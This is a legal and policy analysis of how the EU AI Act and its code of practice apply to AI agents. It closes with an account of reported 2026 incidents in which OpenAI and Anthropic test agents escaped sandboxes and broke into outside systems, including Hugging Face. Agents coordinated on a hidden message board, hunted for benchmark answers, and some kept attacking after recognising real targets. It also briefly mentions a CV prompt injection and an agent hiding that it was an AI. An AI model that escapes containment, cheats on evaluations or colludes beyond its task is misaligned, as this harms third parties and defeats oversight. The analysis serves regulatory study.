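Robustness comes closest to the real problem because it concerns stable behavior when conditions change. The Act explains it mainly through technical faults and remedies such as backups and fail-safe plans. But Claudius gave its stock away without any component failing, so a fail-safe that reacts to faults would not have stopped it. The Act also addresses biased outputs that feed into later decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act largely leaves out other failures, including shifts in an agent's goals and harmful ways of pursuing them.

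Cybersecurity also has to account for deliberate attackers. An applicant might hide an instruction to rank them first in white text on their CV. Nannini and colleagues highlight the need to restrict an agent's privileges outside the model, so that a manipulated model still cannot use tools it should not have. This would stop the hidden instruction from making the agent email all the other candidates, but not from raising the applicant's ranking, because ranking is the agent's job.

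Whether the vendor complies therefore depends on the meaning of "appropriate" and on the requirement that a system be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies. An agent that extracts facts and ranks applicants by fixed criteria could plausibly pass, but one that negotiates with applicants and revises its criteria as it goes would have a much weaker case.

### What the supermarket must do

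Under Article 26, the supermarket, as deployer, must give oversight of the agent to competent people with real authority. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also tell job applicants when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Ryan reports in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* that Luna told candidates it was an AI only if they asked, reasoning that mentioning it in the listing would put good applicants off. An EU employer could not let the agent decide whether to tell them.

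The supermarket can meet all of these duties, but they may be too light. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that, on performance, deployers only have to keep logs and monitor, even though they choose the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings and may have the most control over it. The newsroom trial supports this argument, since the same software behaved very differently after the *Journal* opened the chat to many more people. The duty to follow the vendor's instructions partly answers the concern. If those instructions forbid the supermarket to let applicants chat with the agent that ranks them, the supermarket must comply, but the vendor has to think of the restriction first.

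### When behavior drifts

An agent's behavior can change after release because the vendor replaces the model, the agent's notes accumulate, or old information drops out of the context window. Andon Labs attributed ordering problems at the Stockholm café to the last of these. The agent there bought 6,000 napkins, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. After such a change, a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers of recruitment systems carry out this assessment themselves. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined the changes in advance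 and documented them.

Deliberate changes fit this rule well enough, although they could mean constant work. Between the first and second phases, Anthropic changed Claudius's model, prompt and tools and added a supervisor. It describes no clean break between the phases because it kept adjusting the setup throughout. A recruitment vendor that worked this way would have to check at every adjustment whether its assessment still covered the product.

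Drift that nobody ordered is much harder to classify. Suppose the recruiters' feedback leads the agent to note that cashiers over 50 tend to leave early, and it starts to rank older applicants lower. The code is the same, but the agent now discriminates by age. The exception covers changes that the provider determined in advance, not every consequence of a planned feature. The vendor might argue that it planned for the agent to keep notes, but it did not plan for this note. It is also unclear whether the supermarket made the modification by giving the feedback. If it did, Article 25 would make the supermarket the provider.

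Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This seems right, because a provider cannot show that behavior is compliant without knowing what has changed. But the conclusion does not rule out every agent with a memory. A vendor could keep dated copies of the agent's notes, fix the model version, and run the same 500 test applications through the agent every week. If the agent's ranking of them moved beyond a limit set in the original assessment, the vendor would restore the earlier notes. An agent that rewrites its notes with no such record could not lawfully be used in recruitment.

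### Scope and fit

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers agents like this one, but argue that its tools fit agents badly because it assumes a static artifact with the same boundary and much the same risks after deployment. They grant that this arguably suits conventional AI, and even generative AI. With agents, however, many failures emerge only in use and in contact with others. They give the example of German gas stations, where researchers found that adaptive pricing software had colluded to raise margins at consumers' expense. Testing one station's software before sale would not necessarily have revealed the collusion.

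The example of the recruitment agent supports much of this argument, since its weakest points, consistency and drift, both concern what happens after the assessment. But the Act is less static than the criticism suggests. It requires risk management throughout a system's life, logs that help reveal modifications, and monitoring by providers after sale. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves call Article 9 a partial corrective. The conformity assessment is the static part, because it certifies a product at one moment and everything afterward depends on the provider noticing that the product has changed.

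*Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet for the think tank The Future Society, tries to close the gap by dividing the work among companies. Its measures cover four areas: risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls during deployment, and human oversight. Model providers would build the basic infrastructure, system providers would adapt it to their products, and deployers would apply it in daily use. For the recruitment agent, this might mean a model that reliably supports interruption, a vendor that builds the stop control and limits the agent's tools, and a supermarket that trains recruiters to use both. The division is sensible, but it depends on each company passing on what it knows. A model provider must give vendors a good understanding of its model's capabilities and limitations, yet Gardhouse and colleagues note that it could offer only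 high-level caveats and that vendors have few ways under the Act to demand more.

### Standards and contracts

Nannini and colleagues, who defend the Act's functional wording, look to harmonised standards to supply the detail. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, and the standards bodies have publicly recognised that agents raise distinct problems.

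In early 2026, only the draft standard on quality management had completed its public consultation. The drafts on risk management, on logging and human oversight, on accuracy and robustness, and on cybersecurity had not. The standards bodies introduced a shortcut for the most delayed drafts and aimed to finish by the end of the year, but by October they had published only the quality management standard. The Future Society predicted in a report that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. Nannini and colleagues found that recent research on attacks against agents had come too late for the cybersecurity draft they examined.

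A vendor can comply without a standard, but it must then justify its own choices, such as how many test applications are enough. Contracts can settle some of these questions sooner. The supermarket could insist on weekly tests, advance notice of model changes and a right to inspect the agent's notes. A large chain has the bargaining power to get such terms, but a café with three employees will probably have to accept the vendor's. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience of software providers shifting risk management onto their users, and a vendor could do the same through its contracts.

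## The EU code of practice for the most capable models

The EU's product rules place few requirements on the hotel's purchasing agent, because buying towels is not a high-risk use. The company that trained the agent's model has separate duties, which are heaviest for models with systemic risk. The EU's code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. It describes agents in more detail than the Act does, but it covers only model providers.

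### When a model carries systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Crossing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

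Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, which include the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model trained with relatively little compute could therefore qualify if it worked unusually well as an agent. The Commission would designate the model rather than the agent, so if a vendor's scaffolding made an ordinary model highly autonomous, any new duties would fall on the company that trained the model.

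The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, so it is less likely to miss the efficiently trained models that Kaplan described. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter worry that the threshold will cover too many models. In a statement on the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, whereas estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They urge the Commission to raise the threshold or consider measures other than compute.

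Article 55 gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

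Of the code's duties, the duty to reduce risks from a model's use applies most broadly to agents, because it covers what other companies do with the model.

### The code and its signatories

The Act states these duties in a few lines, which the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) expands into 40 pages. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that neither follows the code nor complies with a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting Article 55. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

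The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

A signatory must write a general safety framework and then apply it to each model. It identifies the systemic risks, analyzes them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must finish this process before putting the model on the EU market, and must give the AI Office a report justifying the decision.

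### The risks a signatory must assess

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- **Cyber offence:** help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- **Harmful manipulation:** distortion of the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

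The code names deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to new goals among the possible causes of loss of control. An agent could show all of these, but the code's definition of loss of control refers to a model. Suppose the hotel cannot stop a purchasing agent that keeps starting new subagents, while the AI company can still cut off the vendor's access to the model. The hotel has lost control of its agent, but the company could argue that it has not lost control of its model. If the weights are public, the company cannot cut off access. The code's recitals favor a broader reading of the definition, because they call for interpretation in light of the chapter's purpose.

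Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or threats to privacy. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. An agent paying twice for towels would not be a systemic risk, even if it happened in all 200 hotels.

### How the code describes agents

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, and much of the list could describe an agent. The capabilities include operating autonomously, planning over long periods, learning new tasks, evading human oversight and using tools. The tendencies include colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them. The appendix also lists a model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and other AI systems, how many copies can work in parallel, how closely people supervise it and how it interacts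 with other AI.

These lists have some legal force. Under the code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a provider probably cannot leave out autonomy or tool use when it considers sources of risk. But autonomy and tool use are treated as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. The provider has to consider what autonomy adds to the danger of cyberattacks, for example, and may conclude that autonomy adds little. The code does not require a separate test for each entry on the lists.

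### Testing with tools and scaffolding

A model that cannot break into a computer network with a single answer may succeed when scaffolding lets it run commands, read error messages and try again. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires signatories to draw out a model's full abilities during testing (elicitation). The tests must at least match the skill of likely misusers and the context in which the provider expects customers to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools. Signatories must also reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities during a test.

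The expected context includes products the provider is planning or considering. It also includes products that already use similar models, if the provider knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. A provider therefore cannot test a bare chatbot and ignore the agents its customers build. Because existing products count only if the provider knows about them, the rule could discourage providers from looking for them, although separate duties to research each risk and monitor released models make it harder to remain unaware.

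The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published tests of eight AI developers with this requirement. The methods it records include flexible limits on how much text a model may process in cyberattack tests, and weapons tests that count as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. These methods show what one model can do with more time and more tries, but not how a group of agents behaves.

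Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one that has already passed or the provider cannot find anyone qualified. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. A problem that develops only after an agent has a year of accumulated notes will not appear in that time unless the testers simulate the notes.

### Requirements and choices

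Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are appropriate and robust against deliberate attack. One of its eight examples concerns "safe ecosystems of AI agents" and mentions model identification, special communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. A signatory does not have to use any of the eight if its other safeguards are sufficient.

Elsewhere, too, the chapter combines firm requirements with choices that providers make for themselves.

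| Subject | What every signatory must do | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Assess the four named risks and look for others | Which other risks count as systemic |
| Acceptable risk | Set measurable tiers for the four risks, with at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |
| Testing | Match the expected scaffolding and tools | Which uses it can reasonably expect |
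| Safeguards | Use appropriate ones that withstand attack | Which ones to use, and whether any are specific to agents |
| Monitoring | Gather information about the model after release | Which methods to use |
| Incidents | Report serious ones within fixed deadlines | How much detail the severity calls for |

The choice of tiers matters most, because the tiers determine whether the provider may release the model. The code requires providers to define them by the model's capabilities and lets them add other measures, such as the model's tendencies. It does not require any tier to depend on how many agents run on the model or how much those agents can spend.

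### When a customer adds fifty subagents

Suppose an AI company assesses a model in January, finds the risks acceptable and releases it. The tests included a web browser and up to five subagents. In June, the vendor of the hotel's purchasing software gives its agent permanent memory, access to payments and the ability to start fifty subagents.

The vendor does not become the provider of the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even companies that modify or fine-tune a model become providers only in exceptional cases, and this vendor has not changed the weights. The AI company therefore remains responsible for the model and still has several things to do.

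The company's January assessment should already have covered reasonably foreseeable uses. These include the use of memory, payment tools and subagents, which are ordinary features of agents in 2026. It is much less clear whether the company should have tested fifty subagents rather than five.

After release, the company must monitor how the model performs, for example through user feedback or public forums. It does not have to inspect the vendor's product. It must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code lists new tools and major changes in how customers build the model into products as possible grounds. One vendor's towel agent would probably not be grounds for an update, but thousands of customers making the same change might be. Even without such grounds, the company must normally send an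 updated report every six months for its most capable models.

The company must report any serious incident that its model contributes to. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. It runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must also tell customers how to report incidents, but the code cannot require the vendor to use that channel.

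The Act leaves many other steps voluntary. Neither company has to tell the AI Office about the fifty subagents. Because the product is not high-risk, the vendor does not have to test the finished agent. The AI company does not have to test this particular combination. Nobody has to limit the number of subagents, give them identifiers, log what they do or examine how they affect one another.

Using a model at a larger scale can produce more errors even if the model stays the same. Suppose it sends a payment to the wrong account in one of every 10,000 tool calls. A test of 500 calls would show no such error about 95 percent of the time. Fifty subagents that each make 200 calls a day would send about one payment a day to the wrong account. These losses are not a systemic risk, so the AI company has no duty under the code to prevent them. Contract and payment law would have to determine who pays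 for them.

If the AI company sells the purchasing agent itself, however, it must monitor the model as part of that product. If it adds a payment tool that materially undermines its case for accepting the risks, it must also complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

### What a duty on the model can reach

A duty on the model provider affects every agent that runs on the model. One change to the model's training could affect all 800 instances in the 200 hotels, along with thousands of other products, without their vendors doing anything. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that this is the better approach for some risks. For example, preventing a model from repeating sensitive training data is more reliable than requiring each vendor to build its own filter. They also consider the code a comparatively comprehensive and adaptive framework for testing how agents perform. The argument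 for placing duties on model providers is strongest for dangers that come from the model's weights, such as skill at writing attack software or a tendency to deceive.

The code is weaker against dangers that develop over time. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its safeguards work better against a single harmful request than against an agent that gradually adopts bad strategies, or one that an attacker steers through a series of harmless-looking tasks. Outside evaluations take place at intervals and can easily miss both problems.

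In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) ask the AI Office for guidance on which uses of a model in agents its provider must foresee, and on how the provider should guard against loss of control. They also ask who must deal with risks that arise only between agents, when no single output is harmful. For example, fifty purchasing agents might each place a modest order and together empty a supplier's warehouse. The code lists such interactions as a source of risk, but Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that it does not explain how to reduce the risk or whether model providers are responsible for it.

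This seems to be the most serious gap. A vendor could appoint a leader among its agents, which helped in one of the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, but the vendor of an ordinary product has no duty to do so.

Another criticism is that providers still partly define safety by their own criteria, including when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Signatories already have to justify to the AI Office why they accept risks and keep a record of key decisions for it. The criticism therefore applies more to what the public can see, which may be only a summary, than to what the regulator can see.

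### Staff, guidance and revisions

Officials must be able to check these justifications. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025. Its evaluation unit had 36 when the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chapter's lead drafters had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act. The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the enforcement power took effect.

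The shortage of staff partly supports the decision to regulate models, since 36 people could monitor 15 model providers far more easily than thousands of vendors. But it also makes the providers' discretion more worrying, because officials who cannot repeat a test have to rely largely on the provider's account of it.

No revision of the code and no detailed guidance on agents appear to have come out by early December 2026. In October the Commission published a study of one of the code's commitments, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, but it deals with who inside a company should manage risk. A recent AI Office call for tenders on technical help with AI safety is more relevant, because one lot covers evaluating the safety and security of agents. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently.

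The code's lead drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, for instance every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act, so until then an agent may run on a model whose provider does not yet have to follow it.

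## The 2026 escapes from testing at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under the EU's code of practice, providers of models with systemic risk must assess the risk of loss of control. In July 2026 two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had broken into other organizations' computer systems. Nobody at either company had directed the agents at those targets. The agents were still being tested, which is now the main obstacle to applying the EU AI Act to the break-ins.

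### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

During a test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. ExploitGym tests how well a model can attack software, and OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and were supposed to have no general internet access and no contact with agents on other tasks.

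OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to Internal Model 1 (IM1), a research model that the company did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Sol was OpenAI's most powerful publicly available model at the time (Fortune, 2026), which is important to the legal argument.

The trouble began on May 12, two months before the breach, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal service that the sandboxes shared. Agents gradually turned the service into a message board, and on May 26 one of them reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the next alarm did not know how significant these events were. On July 4 the agents' traffic made the service fail. The security team rebuilt it,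 which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents were on the internet again and had a new message board.

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems over the following days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, says the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, its staff connected the alert to the intrusion a day later, and the company informed Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

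OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents looked for the solutions elsewhere, and Hugging Face was a likely place to find them. Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they kept going because they had read a public description of the test, which set a stricter standard than OpenAI applied.

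Multiple agent instances carried out the breach together. Some looked for ways in, others looked for login details, and others coordinated. One agent stopped because its task did not cover attacks on an outside company, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Several declined to take part. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary by Küsters for the think tank cep, likewise describes a collective of instances that shared discoveries rather than one rogue agent.

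The agents' behavior depended on their scaffolding as well as on the model. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during the same test, and found that the standing instructions and control software of its commercial product can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The company had also built monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both the measurement and the estimate bear on what OpenAI could have prevented, and therefore on any claim of negligence.

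OpenAI has since locked away IM1's weights, tightened its sandboxes and paused part of its training. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company published its account on August 26.

### Claude models and three outside organizations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organizations. The earliest cases date from April. Irregular, a company that builds and helps run tests for Anthropic, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

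The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact. In each run, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but it continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company. Its reasoning had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but concluded that the internet was not real. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real.

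Anthropic began the review on July 23 and halted its cybersecurity tests that day. By July 24 it had found all three incidents. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it reached had not noticed the incidents. Outside testing has since resumed with additional safeguards, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, and contrasts them with OpenAI's case, in which agents defeated a barrier. The open connection supports that view. The four runs of Opus 4.7 support it less well, because the model continued despite evidence that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that someone could have checked the connection before the tests began.

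Meta has made a similar disclosure, Axios reports, so the problem extends beyond two companies.

### The AI Office asks for information

The European Commission was in talks with both companies by July 31, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, allowing it to compel them to answer.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains how the AI Office's powers build on one another. The Office can demand information under Article 91, and an incomplete or misleading reply can lead to a fine. If the information is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 and require technical access, including to source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission require safeguards, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market.

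News reports give different dates for the first requests because they describe two separate events. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, its first regulatory move under the Act. So the first requests went out in August. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the safety requests skipped some developers already in close dialogue with officials. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those skipped.

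Requests to these two companies became public in October. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, named both in an interview that Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) covered on October 12. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the AI Office had found those documents insufficient. Bloomberg also dates the requests about the breaches to October. The most likely sequence is a general round of requests in August, then specific requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn.

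On October 9 Virkkunen addressed the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, which the European Commission had convened for a special meeting on incidents of loss of control. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen described requests on three topics, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The same day, Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). On October 14, in Dublin, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use as its subjects. Neither speech explained how the Act applies to a model still under test.

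On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report and a spokesperson's statement that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Officials had asked, among other things, whether the breaches affected organizations based in the EU. No proceeding had opened by December 6.

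The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Three percent is the higher amount when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The 7 percent ceiling mentioned in the Reuters interview applies to the practices the Act bans outright.

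### What the Act exempts

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. The exclusion has no time limit. A model that a university builds only to study language stays outside the Act even while researchers use it every day.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Such activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(63) similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from its definition of a general-purpose model.

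Much therefore depends on what counts as release. Article 3 defines placing a model on the market as first making it available in the EU, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or for the developer's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics may lose the exemption by posting their code and models online alongside a paper. Under these definitions, a doctoral student's free upload of a model can bring it under the Act more easily than the model's breaking into another company's systems.

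The models in the summer's incidents fall on different sides of the line.

| Model | Status | Article 2(6): scientific research only | Article 2(8): testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 (OpenAI) | Internal, not intended for release | Arguable | Applies |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Publicly available | Does not apply | No longer applies |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Commercial models | Does not apply | Applies only to tests before release |
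| Anthropic's research test model | Internal | Arguable | Applies |

The Article 2(6) exemption only arguably covers the internal models, because it is limited to models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A company that studies a model partly to improve the products it sells also has a commercial purpose. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, treat research aimed at products separately, and Article 2(8) covers it.

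Article 2(8) does not exempt any test of a Claude model that took place after that model went on sale in the EU. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the tests as taking place before deployment. In its own account, Anthropic says only that the earliest incidents were in April, and does not match each test to a release date.

The Commission has its strongest case with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could object that it tested Sol with reduced safeguards, so the tested version was not the product on sale. But the Act regulates the model separately from the system around it, and removing filters outside the model does not produce a new model. The case is weakened by how much less Sol's agents did than IM1's, which carried out the main intrusion. Sol's agents repeated one step of the attack and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

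### Three readings of the same events

Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, quotes the interview at length in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Küsters similarly concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's rules on incident reports because of Article 2(8).

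Scannell's argument fits the definitions closely. OpenAI did not supply IM1 to anyone, and breaking into Hugging Face was not IM1's intended purpose. The exception for testing in real-world conditions does not change this, because Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. Anthropic's tests took place on the real internet, but nobody set them up to do so. The argument goes too far only for models already on sale, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market.

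The requirement that testing comply with other EU law does not seem to bring the escapes under the AI Act, even though a break-in may well violate computer crime or data protection rules. The sentence reads as a reminder that those rules still apply, not as a condition of the exemption. If it were a condition, a laboratory that broke a minor employment rule would also bring its model under the AI Act.

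An anonymous Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reports that the breach affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

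This reading has little support in the Act's text. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU market, but that definition determines which dangers a provider must assess, not whether the Act covers the model. Coverage depends on whether someone supplied the model, and an escape supplies it to nobody. The comparison with a virus also weakens the Commission's argument, because the EU regulates laboratories that handle genetically modified microorganisms through a separate directive on contained use rather than by extending its product rules to leaks.

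In practice, too, the Act's main duties, to assess and reduce risk, only help if a developer carries them out before a model escapes. If the Act begins to apply at the escape, the developer has no duty to contain the model until containment has already failed.

The Commission might instead rely on Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers outside the EU if people use their AI system's output in the EU. In a memorandum on the internal use of AI, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for dangerous behavior, argues that this could include a foreign developer that shares an internal system's output with staff in Europe. The argument is plausible for ordinary internal use but less so for a break-in, because the recitals describe output that the developer intends for use in the EU. Even if the provision applied, Article 2(8) would exempt testing before release.

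People who spoke to Bloomberg made the most promising argument for the Commission, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because the duty to reduce systemic risks extends to those that stem from a model's development. The Commission also requires providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so some duties begin before a sale. EU courts read laws in light of their purpose, and a duty to reduce the risks of development would mean little if it never applied during development.

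This argument is stronger for models that a company sells, because the Commission can then ask how the company managed their risks from the start, including in tests. That covers Sol, as well as Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 if Anthropic has placed them on the EU market. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are already providers, the Commission could also argue that their general safety frameworks were inadequate. The argument is weaker for IM1, because OpenAI never planned to sell it and a developer becomes the provider of a model by releasing it. If this reading is correct, a company can keep its most capable model inside its own laboratory indefinitely and owe the EU no risk assessment for it.

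Timing weakens every version of the case, because all the known break-ins took place before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on August 2, 2026. The duties already applied, but the companies can argue that the Commission may not fine them for earlier conduct. The Commission would do better to rely on shortcomings that continued after that date, or on incomplete replies to its requests. Under Article 101 it must also show intent or negligence, and OpenAI's account of the warnings in late May would help it do so. The EU's Court of Justice has full power to review any fine, so it would probably decide how far the exemption reaches.

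### Routes that do not depend on release

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken a different approach. By September 30 it had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, and on October 14 it sent the two companies civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents, according to news reports that Bot Mutiny summarizes. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which has no exemption for research and can apply whether or not a model has been released. A company can violate the ban by promising customers a level of safety it does not maintain.

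The FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. OpenAI says that the events did not affect its customers' data, and the direct victims were businesses. The FTC would have to show that the breach harmed, or was likely to harm, the users of those businesses, or find a misleading statement.

A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The computer crime law fits the case better than the AI Act in one respect, because it concerns the break-in itself and applies whatever the model's status. California's separate frontier AI law addresses loss of control directly.

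Two elements of the computer crime law will be difficult for the plaintiff. The law punishes people who knowingly access a computer without permission, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not know about the access to Hugging Face until July 20. The agents did write in their reasoning that the access was "arguably unauthorized", but a court would have to decide whether text that a model produces can show what a company knew. If it cannot, the plaintiff would have to rely on what employees had seen in May, which was unauthorized internet access and not an attack on anyone. The law also gives the right to sue to owners and lessees of the computers or data who suffer a loss, so a nonprofit must explain why it can sue when Hugging Face has not.

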